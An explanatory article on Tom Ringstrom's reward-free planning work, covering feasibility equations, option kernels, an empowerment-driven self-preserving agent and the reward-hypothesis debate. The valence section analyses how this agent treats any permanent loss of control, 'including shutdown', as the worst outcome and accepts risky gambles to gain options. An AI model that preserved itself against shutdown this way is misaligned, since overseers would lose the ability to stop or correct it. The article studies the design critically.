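# Tom Ringstrom on agents that plan and preserve themselves without reward

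## Who is Tom Ringstrom, and what problem did his early planning work address?

Thomas J. (Tom) Ringstrom is a computer scientist who works on two problems, long-horizon planning and intrinsic motivation. In long-horizon planning, an agent (anything that chooses actions, whether a program or an animal) has to reach many goals in sequence while keeping track of things like hunger and thirst. In intrinsic motivation, an agent has to come up with its own goals. Most theory in this area belongs to reinforcement learning, which treats an agent as a maximiser of reward, a number it receives as it acts. Ringstrom argues that both problems get easier without reward. In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) go further and call the reward-based view a barrier to progress on large planning problems.

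According to his website, Ringstrom studied genetics as an undergraduate and turned to computer science because he wanted more abstract principles of biological intelligence. In his PhD dissertation, he makes the general case for dropping reward maximisation. His papers of 2019 and 2020 list him at the University of Minnesota's Department of Computer Science. Paul Schrater, his co-author in 2019 and 2025, is at the same university. In a seminar notice from ShockLab (2025), a research group at the University of Cape Town, Ringstrom describes his aim as understanding autonomous agency through planning and goal setting that need no reward function. He still uses animals as a model. In a talk summarised in SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 6* (2025), his example was Stoffel, a honey badger famous for escaping from its enclosure. Such an escape requires a chain of goals, with no reward given for each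 step.

His link to AI safety is more recent. MATS (2025), a programme that pairs scholars with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security, lists his summer 2025 project under Michael Dennis. The project was about how a planning agent could switch from maximising expected value to some other decision rule.

### Basic concepts

Suppose a woman at home has to get to the railway station. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes her situation with states (at home, in the park, at the station), actions (walk, wait for the bus), the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and usually a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. In this example, each step lasts five minutes and loses her 1 point, and arriving earns her 10. If she walks, she crosses the park and always arrives after two steps. The bus takes one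 step, but each time she waits, there is a 0.2 probability that it doesn't come and she is still at home.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value function gives the expected total of future rewards from a state, often with later rewards discounted. The Bellman equation computes that total for a state from the same quantity at the states that may follow:

v(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) v(x′) }

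Here r is the reward and P is the probability of moving from x to x′ under action a. Walking is worth −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. Waiting for the bus is worth v, where v = −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2v. This gives v = 8.75, so waiting is better.

Suppose the train leaves in eleven minutes. Walking gets her there in time with probability 1, while two chances at the bus give a probability of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. She can't work this out from the figure 8.75 alone, because it combines the chance of arriving, the travel time and the points someone chose to attach to each. SensorimotorAI reports that Ringstrom has this in mind when he calls value functions mere "scorecards". A designer can fix the example by adding the clock to the state and giving the 10 points only for arriving on time. But this makes the set of states larger, and much of Ringstrom's early work concerns the problems this causes.

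An option is a policy with a rule for when it stops, used as one long action. For example, "walk to the station" is an option, and a planner can combine it with other options without considering each footstep. The reward hypothesis is the claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received scalar signal.

### The detective's problem (2019)

Ringstrom and Schrater's *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation* (2019) centers on the example of a detective pursuing a bank robber. Two witnesses, Alice and Bob, leave town for work in the morning. Two suspects, Cat and Dan, will probably flee in the evening. The detective must question both witnesses before arresting either suspect, because the suspects' interrogations depend on the witnesses' evidence. The order within each pair does not matter, so four sequences of visits would solve the case. Traffic blocks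 different roads at different times of day, so a good plan has to account for future blockages.

A reward function over places in the town cannot express this task. Arriving at Cat's door should earn a reward only if Alice and Bob have both talked, but the detective's location is the same whether or not they have. The standard remedy is to include the history in the state. Four sub-goals can be done or not done in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a town of N locations becomes a problem with 16N states. With ten sub-goals it has 1,024N. In general, G sub-goals give 2^G × N states, and according to Ringstrom and Schrater, solving such a problem over T time steps takes on the order of 2^(2G) × N² × T operations. Each additional sub-goal therefore quadruples the work. Changing the task, for example by adding a rule that Dan must come before Cat, also means recomputing the whole value function.

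Their alternative represents the logic of the task separately from the geography of the town and links the two through probabilities. It starts with a set of policies computed before anyone specifies a task. The method divides time into periods in which the obstacles don't move, and the layout in each period is an "environment". For every environment and every location, the set contains a shortest-path policy that goes to that location and stops there. Ringstrom and Schrater compute these policies with Emo Todorov's linearly solvable MDP, in which the agent drifts randomly by default and incurs a cost for each departure from the drift. Replacing the value v with z = exp(−v) turns the Bellman equation into the linear equation z = QPz, where P holds the drift and Q the exponentiated costs. An obstacle has an infinite cost and so a zero in Q, which excludes it from every route. Any other way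 of solving MDPs would work, but this one is fast.

The reachability tensor is a large table of probabilities. One entry might be the probability that the detective, starting from the police station with this morning's road blocks, reaches Alice's house before she leaves. Every policy in the stock ends in one absorbing state, a state with no way out, so textbook formulas for Markov chains yield the mean and variance of the arrival time. Ringstrom and Schrater fit a gamma distribution to those two numbers and compare it with the distribution of the deadline. The table covers two kinds of deadline, the time a goal expires and the time the roads change.

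From the table they compute the feasibility function, κ, which is the probability of reaching a goal g before its deadline from a location i at the start of period k. The equation has the form of a Bellman equation and works backwards from the last period:

κ(i, k) = max over j of { R(i, g, goal's deadline) if j = g; R(i, j, end of period k) × κ(j, k+1) if j ≠ g }

R stands for an entry in the reachability tensor. The detective can head for the goal now, or head for some other place j and continue from there when the roads change. Suppose the long way round to Alice's house succeeds with probability 0.6. The detective can also drive to a closed road, get there before it opens with probability 0.95, and reach Alice from that spot with probability 0.9. The second plan succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so κ is 0.855 and the detective follows the stored policy that leads to the closed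 road, without needing a reward for waiting there.

The last stage is a forward pass through the task, which is written in a simple temporal logic with three operators, "and", "or" and "next". The detective's task is "(Alice and Bob) next (Cat and Dan)", which the rules of the logic expand into the four acceptable sequences. The algorithm multiplies the feasibilities of the successive legs in each sequence and picks the sequence with the highest product. Suppose Bob is the easier witness to catch first, at 0.95, but the detour leaves only a 0.5 chance of finding Alice at home. Starting with Alice gives 0.9, then 0.8 for Bob. If each arrest succeeds with probability 0.9, the products are about 0.38 for Bob first and 0.58 for Alice first. Multiplying makes sense because κ is a probability, whereas a total of points could not be interpreted that way. The resulting policy is non-stationary, meaning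 it changes with time, but it is assembled from stationary parts.

The detective may reach a goal in the middle of a period, but κ refers only to the starts of periods, so the algorithm runs one extra step of the equation for the time remaining. To calculate that time, it needs an arrival time, which is uncertain. Ringstrom and Schrater suggest a cautious choice, the 99th percentile of the arrival time. In their examples, they compute the distribution of arrival times by running the system forward under the policy. The product is therefore an estimate of the probability of success, as they acknowledge. They note that the full distribution of arrival times could also be carried through the sequence.

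The evidence in the 2019 paper is modest. Ringstrom and Schrater compared their method with the history-enlarged MDP by counting operations, but did not run the two against each other. Building the stock takes up to K × N⁴ operations for K environments, which is a lot, but the agent does this only once. Evaluating a new task takes only C × G × N operations, where C is the number of acceptable sequences. C deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The detective has four sequences, but ten goals in any order have 10!, or about 3.6 million, far more than the 1,024 records of history that the method was meant to avoid. The method therefore helps when deadlines and ordering rules leave few acceptable sequences, but when they leave many, the list of sequences explodes in size instead of the number of states.

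The demonstration used a grid-world with three environments, run once in order and once in reverse. Four goals had deadlines. In one task the agent had to visit the two goals on the left before the two on the right, and in the other it had to visit the right-hand pair first. At some points it waited for a wall to open. Both sequences of environments used the same policies and reachability tensor, and reversing the order required recomputing only the feasibility function. Switching tasks within a sequence required only a new forward pass. These examples show that the components work together and can be reused, but they provide little evidence about performance because the paper gives no run times or success rates for them.

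### Jumping from goal to goal (2020)

The following year, Ringstrom worked on the question of scale with two Oxford computer scientists, Hasanbeig and Abate. *Jump Operator Planning* (Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate, 2020), later retitled *Goal Kernel Planning*, leaves out the deadlines and moving obstacles but keeps a record of history, which the 2019 method had avoided. A task state is a string of binary digits, one for each sub-goal. For example, (0,1,0,0,1) means that the agent has completed the second and fifth of five sub-goals. The method enforces ordering rules by giving forbidden changes to the string an infinite cost. In one example, the agent must fetch an axe before chopping wood, and must also collect water. With nine sub-goals there are 2⁹ = 512 possible strings, so on a 20×20 grid the full problem has 512 × 400 = 204,800 states.

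Most of those states are unnecessary. Nothing in the task changes between picking up the axe and reaching the tree, so the planner has no decision to make in the cells along the way. Ringstrom and colleagues therefore replace each stored shortest-path policy with a jump operator, which maps a starting point directly to the goal, with the probability that the agent eventually reaches it. If U holds the policy's movements among non-goal states and H its movements into the goal, the operator is (I − U)⁻¹H, the sum over journeys of every length. The planner then considers only the nine goal locations, which leaves 512 × 9 = 4,608 states. An agent that starts elsewhere needs one extra matrix multiplication to enter this smaller problem.

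Each jump carries the same penalty as the walk it replaces, so the plan still prefers short routes even though the jump discards the route itself. Ringstrom and colleagues prove that, when movements are deterministic, planning with these jumps yields the same values as planning over every step. Determinism also makes the problem linear, so the best way to choose among stored policies can be computed from the principal eigenvector of a matrix. If movements are random, the solution requires an iterative, non-linear calculation.

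The stored policies are most useful when the task changes. If the axe moves to another cell, the stock already contains a policy for reaching that cell, and the planner only has to link the goal "get the axe" to it, a step called remapping. On an open 20×20 grid, the paper's formula gives about 10⁴² nine-goal tasks that one stock could serve, though the count includes tasks with contradictory ordering rules. Some new tasks do not need a new plan. If every distance between sub-goals grows by the same amount, every possible order gets longer by the same total, so the best order stays the best. If the distances change unevenly but the same goals remain reachable from one another, an old plan can still complete the task, provided the calculation ignores travel distance, but its route may no longer be the shortest. In a set of grid-worlds with a cliff that the agent can descend but not climb,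 the old solution no longer applies when goals move so that the cliff separates different ones.

Ringstrom and colleagues compared their planner with value iteration, the standard method of applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, run on the full set of states. They used an ordinary six-core computer and placed the sub-goals at random. With six, eight or ten sub-goals, their planner could handle much larger grids than value iteration could. When they varied the number of sub-goals on grids of 15×15, 30×30 and 60×60 cells, the planner's run time hardly depended on grid size, while value iteration slowed as the grid grew. In a series of tasks with nine sub-goals and two ordering rules on a 20×20 grid, the planner took about 0.002 seconds for each remapped task once the stock was in place. Value iteration had no such stock and had to solve each task from scratch.

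That comparison shows how much the decomposition saves over brute force, but it does not test the planner against other hierarchical methods. It also has little bearing on whether reward is a mistake, since the 2020 planner minimises costs, and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The shortest paths stored in the 2019 work also depend on costs, although the level above them maximises a probability. Ringstrom and colleagues were nevertheless already insisting that "the reward is not the task", meaning that the task should exist as a separate structure that an agent can inspect and reuse.

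The method removes most of the extra work that a large map requires, but computation still grows exponentially with the number of sub-goals, G. The work for each task rises as 2^G × G⁴, because each added sub-goal doubles the number of possible combinations of completed sub-goals. By that formula, twenty sub-goals take about 50,000 times as much arithmetic as nine, which would turn 0.002 seconds into roughly 100 seconds.

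### Papers

- 2019: *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation*, with Schrater.
- 2020: *Jump Operator Planning*, later *Goal Kernel Planning*, with Hasanbeig and Abate.
- 2022, last revised in November 2023: Ringstrom (2022), in *Reward is not Necessary*, introduces a self-preserving agent with no reward signal.
- 2023: a paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.
- 2025: *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, with Schrater.

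## How does the self-preserving agent plan and choose goals without reward?

The planners of 2019 and 2020 carried out tasks written by a person, and an agent that stood still came to no harm. In *Reward is not Necessary*, Ringstrom's Self-Preserving Agent has physiological states that change over time, including an absorbing state that represents death. If the agent fails to plan and act, it can end up trapped there. In the abstract, Ringstrom presents the agent as a proof of principle that a flexible, self-preserving system needs neither a reward signal nor reward maximisation as its objective. The agent plans with "Operator Bellman Equations", which compute where and when a policy will end, and it chooses goals by how much control over the future they bring.

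In 2025, Ringstrom and Schrater generalized the mathematics, for tasks whose rules stay the same over time, and added explicit constraints. They call the result Option Kernel Bellman Equations. The formulas here for feasibility, option kernels and valence come from their 2025 paper, and the claim about self-preservation comes from the 2022 abstract.

### A body made of state-spaces

A state-space is the set of values that one part of the agent's situation can take, such as its place on a map or its level of hydration. In Ringstrom and Schrater's model, each state-space has its own transition probabilities. An "affordance function" connects them by giving the probability that an action at some place changes another part of the situation. Drinking at the lake restores hydration, and everywhere else hydration falls by default. The agent can control its hydration only through what it does on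 the map. Other state-spaces can also affect movement on the map. For example, holding a key opens a door and so changes which moves are possible.

The 2022 paper treats wealth and possessions in the same way. Ringstrom contrasts this with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate value function for each concern. A running total of money rewards can grow for ever, but a video-game character who can carry at most 999 coins gains nothing from finding another when already carrying 999. A state-space for wealth can have a minimum and a maximum, and the agent can spend in one task what it earned in another. The designer of a reward-based agent could also add wealth to the state, but this would enlarge the state just as adding the clock does in the railway example, so much depends on how efficiently a planner can handle the extra state-spaces.

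### The feasibility equation

Ringstrom and Schrater define a task by two functions. The goal function f_g(x, a) is the probability that taking action a in state x meets the goal, and the constraint function f_c(x, a) is the probability that it breaks no constraint. The products f₁ = f_g × f_c and f₂ = (1 − f_g) × f_c are then the probabilities of finishing safely now and of carrying on safely without having finished. The feasibility function κ, which in 2019 gave the chance of meeting a deadline, now gives the probability of reaching the goal without first breaking a constraint:

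κ(x) = max over a of { f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) }

In words, the agent can succeed now, or it can get through this step safely and succeed later. It picks the action that maximizes the total probability of success. As in 2019, this is a Bellman equation for a probability, without discounting.

An agent in a burning building has two routes to the exit. The short route takes one step, which ends at the exit with probability 0.8 and in the fire with probability 0.2. The long route takes a safe step into a side corridor, then a second step that ends at the exit with probability 0.95 and in the fire with probability 0.05. κ is 1 at the exit and 0 in the fire, because f_c is 0 there. Everywhere else f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so κ is the average of its values at the possible next states, which is 0.95 in the side corridor. At the start, the short route gives 0.8 and the long route gives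 1 × 0.95, so the agent takes the long route and κ is 0.95.

A computer finds κ by setting it to 0 everywhere and updating it with the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that this procedure converges, and they note that only starting from 0 guarantees a true probability. In a room sealed off from the exit, for example, the equation reduces to κ = κ, which any number satisfies, so an initial guess of 0.5 would never change.

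If several actions have the same κ, a further equation selects the one with the shortest expected time to success. Time has no other influence, so an agent choosing between a one-step route with a κ of 0.80 and a thousand-step route with a κ of 0.81 takes the longer one. Ringstrom and Schrater admit that their equations encourage overly cautious policies, and they are still working on a better way to calibrate risk.

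### What an option kernel contains

A planner that wants to chain options together needs more than κ. It has to know where each option ends, when, and whether it ends in success or failure. The option kernel η contains all of this, and the computer builds it in the same backward calculation. The part for success is

η⁺(x_f, t_f | x) = f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) η⁺(x_f, t_f − 1 | x′)

where a is the action the policy takes in x. The probability of succeeding at place x_f in exactly t_f steps is the probability of getting through the present step, times the average probability of succeeding there in one step fewer from the next state. An equation of the same form covers failure. For the burning building, the kernel has two entries: success at the exit at step 2, with probability 0.95, and failure in the fire at step 2, with probability 0.05. Adding up the success entries gives κ again.

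The entries always add up to 1, because every run of an option has to end somewhere. A run ends when the agent meets the goal, breaks a constraint, or enters a state from which the goal is impossible. For example, if the agent falls into a pit with smooth walls, the option stops there and counts as a failure, even if the agent broke no constraint. If the goal is impossible from the start, the option stops at step 0 and the planner can discard it.

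Two kernels combine by a standard rule for Markov chains, the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation. The planner multiplies the probability that the first option ends at a given place and time by the probability of what the second option does from there, then adds up the products over all such places and times. If the exit leads straight into a second building just like the first, the combined kernel has three entries:

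| Result | Step | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in the first building | 2 | 0.05 |
| Fire in the second building | 4 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |
| Through both buildings | 4 | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 |

The result is itself an option kernel, so the planner can combine it with others. By contrast, the successor representation, a predictive map popular in neuroscience, gives the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits discounted, and two such maps do not combine into a map for doing one thing after another. Reward-based methods can produce something close to an option kernel, as Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge, but only with extra work. One first finds the reward-maximising policy, then runs it forward to see when and where it reaches a rewarded state.

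### Joining the body to the map

Levels of hydration multiply the number of states just as records of completed sub-goals did in the earlier planners. The main theorem of the 2025 paper lets the agent avoid working on the combined space. It computes the option kernel on the map alone, predicts every other state-space separately, and multiplies the results:

η(z_f, x_f, t_f | z, x) = η(x_f, t_f | x) × Π ρ_k(z_f,k | z_k, t_f)

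Here z stands for the states that are not on the map, such as hydration. The factor ρ_k is the probability that state-space k, following its default drift for t_f steps, ends at z_f,k. Only the elapsed time connects the factors. If the walk to the lake takes six steps and each step uses one unit of water, an agent that sets out with ten units arrives with four, whichever six-step path it took.

The formula holds only if nothing disturbs the drift along the way. Each policy must therefore forbid every action that would trigger a change other than its own goal. On the way to the lake, for example, the agent may not pick up honey. The goal must also not depend on internal states, and the constraints must separate into one factor for each state-space. This short form of the theorem assumes that no event such as death from thirst can happen before the agent arrives. A longer form adds the probability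 of the first such event.

That longer form shows why the kernel has to contain the whole distribution of arrival times. Suppose a journey takes either four or eight steps, with equal probability, and the agent starts with seven units of water and uses one per step. It dies of thirst half the time, even though the average journey of six steps would leave it with one unit.

Some environments have more than one kind of drift. In one of Ringstrom and Schrater's examples, the agent warms up in a hot region and cools down in a cold one, and either extreme kills it. The agent would overheat if it took the direct route to the goal. The planner handles each region separately and finds a sequence of three options, in which the agent goes to the cold region, cools down, and re-enters the hot region nearer the goal before it freezes.

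Separating the body from the map can make the excessive caution worse. For example, a thirsty agent with fifteen units of water might have two routes to a lake. One takes twenty steps and avoids the hazards on the map with probability 0.95, and the other takes five steps and avoids them with probability 0.94. A policy computed on the map alone follows the longer route, and the agent dies on the way. The theorem correctly predicts the death, but the planner can avoid it only if its stock of options includes another one that works.

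### Searching for a plan: the honey badger

The goal kernel collects the option kernels for all the goals and joins them to the predictions for the other state-spaces. The agent finds a plan by searching a tree. It predicts the place, time and bodily condition that each option would lead to from its present state, then does the same from each of those predicted states.

The paper's main example is a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend on the far side of a mountain range. A door in the mountain pass needs a key, and a sleeping bear guards the key. The smell of honey or flowers would wake the bear, so the badger has to fetch the key before collecting either. It must also avoid a fire and drink at the lake to stay alive. Each move goes in the intended direction 95% of the time.

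The best sequence of options succeeds with probability 0.3 and breaks a constraint with probability 0.7. The badger knows these probabilities before it takes a step, and how much of the risk comes from each stage. The search also rejected other branches, including one in which the badger chose a goal that made the rest of the task logically impossible and one in which it was certain to die of thirst.

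To find logical dead ends quickly, the agent first solves only the task's logic, as if it could complete any sub-goal at will. Ringstrom and Schrater call this "sublimation" and prove that the result is an upper limit on the feasibility of the full task. If no order of sub-goals satisfies the logic, the full task is impossible. An order that does satisfy it may still require a walk that is too long to survive.

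The badger might also be able to do better than 0.3. Its policy corrects for stray steps within each option, but the list of options is fixed in advance. If the badger arrives late at the lake, it can't change its next goal, even though that might be better. A closed-loop plan would specify what to do next after every possible outcome, but Ringstrom and Schrater have no method for computing one by tree search when outcomes are uncertain. They list this as an important open problem.

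Another admitted weakness is that the tree can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. In one example, a driver takes passengers from two hotels to the airport for $1 a trip and needs $10 to enter a bar. Earning the money takes thirty stops with three options at each, so there are 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible sequences. If the agent stores a whole trip as one long action, it makes only ten choices among four options, which gives about a million sequences. But plans made only of these long actions are not guaranteed to solve every problem.

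Ringstrom and Schrater prove that tree search finds an optimal plan in a deterministic world if the agent has an option for reaching each state with each final action. On a large map, that is far too many options to search. A much smaller set is enough when the state-spaces other than the map change only through the agent's actions, as a list of completed sub-goals does. Neither guarantee applies to the badger, because its steps are unreliable and its hydration falls by itself.

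### Empowerment

So far someone still has to supply the goals. Ringstrom and Schrater raise this objection themselves, saying that replacing rewards with goals seems only to change the question from where rewards come from to where goals come from. They answer it with empowerment. Ringstrom had argued in the 2023 workshop paper *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization* that this measure could generate goals for an agent that learns throughout its life.

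Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It treats the agent's actions as messages and its future states as what arrives at the other end of the line. For sequences of n actions from a state x,

E_n(x) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(A_n ; X_n | x)

The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all probability distributions over action sequences, which engineers call the channel capacity. In a deterministic world the actions determine the outcome, so I equals the uncertainty about the outcome, which is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. Empowerment is then log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach, so one outcome gives 0 bits, four give 2, and eight give 3.

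Noise lowers an agent's empowerment. An agent with two buttons that each reliably open a different door has 1 bit. If each button opens the wrong door 10% of the time, the agent has about 0.53 bits. If each press opens one of the doors at random, it has none, even though a door still opens every time.

Computing empowerment from single actions is practical only over short distances. An agent with four moves has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, sequences of twenty steps. Ringstrom and Schrater therefore compute it on the goal kernel, where each action is an option and three options may span the map. The outcomes are full descriptions of place, body, task and time. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) describes a different approach by Leibfried and colleagues, who put empowerment into a Bellman equation alongside reward, with a weight on each. Their agent accumulates empowerment at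 each step along its path, whereas Ringstrom's compares its empowerment at the end of a plan with its empowerment at the beginning.

Ringstrom and Schrater demonstrate the advantage of the goal kernel with a key and a locked door. The value of the key is the agent's empowerment with it minus its empowerment without it, everything else being equal. They computed this for every cell of a grid-world, over sequences of three. The key had value only near the door when they used single actions, but across the whole map when they used the goal kernel. Without the key the agent could perform just one task, so its empowerment was 0 everywhere. The difference in range is partly built into the set-up, because three journeys can reach a distant door but three steps can't. Still, an agent deciding whether to fetch a key is usually not beside the door, so it needs the longer range.

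### Valence and self-preservation

Valence is the change in empowerment that a plan brings about:

valence = expected empowerment where the plan ends − empowerment now

The agent chooses the plan with the highest valence. For example, an agent that is short of water and can complete four different journeys has 2 bits of empowerment. A drink at the lake would allow eight journeys, or 3 bits, so the plan to drink has a valence of +1. A plan that ends in death has a valence of −2. Death is an absorbing state, so every option leads to the same outcome and empowerment there is log₂ 1 = 0.

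This way of scoring plans leads the agent to preserve itself. Empowerment can't be negative, so a plan that is certain to end in death gets the lowest possible score, and the agent needs no separate penalty for dying. Ringstrom can describe its self-preservation as anticipatory because the agent acts before it is near death, when thirst has already reduced the number of journeys it can complete. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) similarly combines agents that tend towards terminal states with a drive to maximise empowerment, which it likens to Nietzsche's will to power.

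The same calculation applies to losses short of death. According to SensorimotorAI, Ringstrom used the example of a lost passport in his 2025 talk. He explained the traveller's panic as a sudden drop in empowerment, since the traveller can no longer get home or take any other trip abroad.

Valence counts outcomes without ranking them, however. Eight dull rooms score higher than four interesting ones, and dying of thirst scores the same as any other permanent loss of control, including shutdown. Valence is also an average, so the agent will risk death for a large enough gain in possible outcomes. For example, a safe plan that leaves it with four outcomes has a valence of 0. A gamble that yields eight outcomes with probability 0.7 and death with probability 0.3 has a valence of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.1, so the agent takes the gamble. It would accept any risk of death below one in three for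 the same gain of one bit. The agent can therefore choose a dangerous goal, even though it would walk a thousand steps to make a given goal slightly safer.

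## Does his work refute the reward hypothesis?

The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a received scalar signal. It is a claim about what reward can express. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim, that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They accept that a trainer could, in principle, produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, but they argue that the abilities would appear even if the reward were for something much simpler. For example, a squirrel that only tries to reduce its hunger must still recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location.

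Ringstrom's 2022 title, *Reward is not Necessary*, is compatible with both hypotheses, because reward could be unnecessary and still be sufficient. To refute the reward hypothesis, he would need a goal that no reward can express, and to refute Silver and colleagues, an ability that reward maximisation cannot produce. He makes a stronger claim in his 2023 workshop abstract, where he calls reward maximisation "insufficient" for open-ended agency because the control problems are too complex.

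Ringstrom and Schrater make four arguments against reward:

- No one can specify in advance a reward for every combination of place, bodily condition and progress on a task.
- A value function loses the record of which event happens when.
- No one knows how to split the value function of a large problem with few rewards into local value functions that add up to it.
- A reward does not explain why anything matters to the agent.

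None of these arguments identifies a goal that reward cannot express, so they don't refute the reward hypothesis. The argument about what matters concerns explanation, and the others concern how hard reward is to work with.

### What reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

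- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change their order.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

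If the axioms hold, the worth u of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The discount γ can differ from step to step, an idea Bowling and colleagues take from a 2017 paper by Martha White.

They do not discuss Ringstrom's equations, but the feasibility equation has exactly this form. The reward is f₁, the chance of finishing safely now, and the discount is f₂, the chance of carrying on safely. In the burning building, the agent earns 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The discount is 1 along the way and 0 at the exit and in the fire, where the problem ends. The expected total reward is 0.95 for the long route and 0.8 for the short one, the same as κ. Ringstrom and Schrater cite White's paper for f₂. They say their solutions do not correspond directly to those of standard Bellman equations, which is true if "standard" means a single fixed discount. But a reward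 maximiser with these settings would choose the same routes as their agent.

The rule that breaks ties by time violates the continuity axiom. Let A be reaching the exit for certain in one step, B reaching it for certain in two, and C the fire. Ringstrom's agent prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires a gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. But any gamble with a chance of fire has a lower κ than B, and a gamble with no chance of fire is just A, which the agent prefers to B. So no reward of the kind Bowling and colleagues describe can represent the full ranking.

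This exception matters little in practice, because in any one finite environment a constant discount slightly below 1 leads to the same choices. In the burning building, any discount above 0.842 favours the long route. An agent needs a discount above about 0.999988 to choose a thousand-step route with a κ of 0.81 over a one-step route with a κ of 0.80. No discount below 1 works in every environment, because routes can always be longer, and a discount of exactly 1 ignores time.

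Other researchers have found goals that are harder to express as reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward that depends only on the present state and action can express certain tasks. One such task is to take different actions in two states, when it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. Adding the earlier action to the state solves that problem. A limit on risk is harder to accommodate. Suppose an agent maximises its income but may accept at most a 10% chance of death. It prefers staying at home unpaid to a job that pays $100 and has a 20% chance of killing it. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether its choice takes effect or it stays at home anyway. Choosing the job now carries only a 10% risk, so the agent switches to it, which violates the independence axiom. Ringstrom's constraints avoid this difficulty because they are combined into a single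 probability of success, but for the same reason κ cannot express a separate limit on risk.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, add that completeness excludes goals whose parts can't be compared, as some philosophers think is true of happiness and justice. They also cite a proof by Skalse and Abate (Ringstrom's co-author in 2020) that Markov rewards cannot capture risk-sensitive or multi-criteria objectives. These results limit the reward hypothesis more than Ringstrom's planner does. Abel and colleagues nevertheless recommend a nuanced view of the hypothesis, in which researchers know what they give up when they write a goal as a reward.

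Choosing the plan with the highest valence can also be expressed as maximising reward, although Ringstrom and Schrater do not present it that way. Valence subtracts the agent's current empowerment, which is the same for every plan, so the subtraction cannot change which plan has the highest valence. For the thirsty agent with 2 bits, drinking, staying put and dying have valences of +1, 0 and −2 and leave it with 3, 2 and 0 bits, so the order is the same by either measure. The agent therefore maximises expected final empowerment, and a designer could give it that amount as a reward when the plan ends. The subtraction is still useful for describing a change as a gain or a loss, as with the lost passport.

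Self-preservation doesn't require a special kind of objective either. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) had already reduced survival to reinforcement learning with a particular reward function.

Empowerment, however, depends on the agent's model of the world, so the same situation changes in value when the agent learns that a key opens a door. A reward attached only to states of the world cannot reflect such changes. The designer would have to include the agent's model in the state, which is possible in theory but makes the problem much larger.

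### What reward makes easy to compute

The argument about specifying rewards is weaker than it first appears. A map of 400 cells, ten levels of hydration and eight combinations of possessions give 32,000 situations, but a designer doesn't have to write a reward for each one. AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues use as an example, received 0 until the end of a game of Go and then +1 for winning or −1 for losing. A designer could likewise give the honey badger a reward of 1 for delivering the honey and flowers and staying alive, which is no harder to write than a goal function. The difficulty is working out what to do when the reward comes so late. Ringstrom and Schrater make a stronger argument when they call value functions over all these combinations brittle, since a change in the reward or the world can make the old values useless.

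The burning building shows what a value function loses. Suppose the exit earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the agent discounts each step by a constant factor:

| Discount | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.95 × 0.9² = 0.7695 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.95 × 0.8² = 0.608 |

The agent takes the long route with a discount of 0.9 and the short one with 0.8, although nothing about the building or the fire has changed. The number 0.7695 is also ambiguous. A one-step route that succeeds with probability 0.855 has the same value. The option kernel keeps the probability and the number of steps apart, and Ringstrom and Schrater show how to calculate a discounted value from it:

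v(x) = Σ η(x_f, t_f | x) γ^(t_f) r(x_f)

The kernel cannot be recovered from v, because many different kernels give the same v. But κ loses information too, since it can be 0.95 whether the agent needs two steps or two thousand. The advantage therefore comes from computing the kernel. A reward maximiser could also compute one, though it would need the extra forward calculation that Ringstrom and Schrater describe.

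They also grant a case in which an ordinary value function keeps all the information. In a "first-exit" problem, the agent pays a cost c for each step until it reaches the goal, where the remaining cost is 0:

v(x) = min over a of { c + Σ P(x′ | x, a) v(x′) }

If the outcome of every move is certain, dividing the value v by the cost per step c gives the number of steps to the goal. With a cost of 2 per step, a value of 12 means that the goal is six steps away, and an infinite value means that the agent can't reach it. Ringstrom and Schrater show that in this case the success probability, the time and the best policy match those from their own equations.

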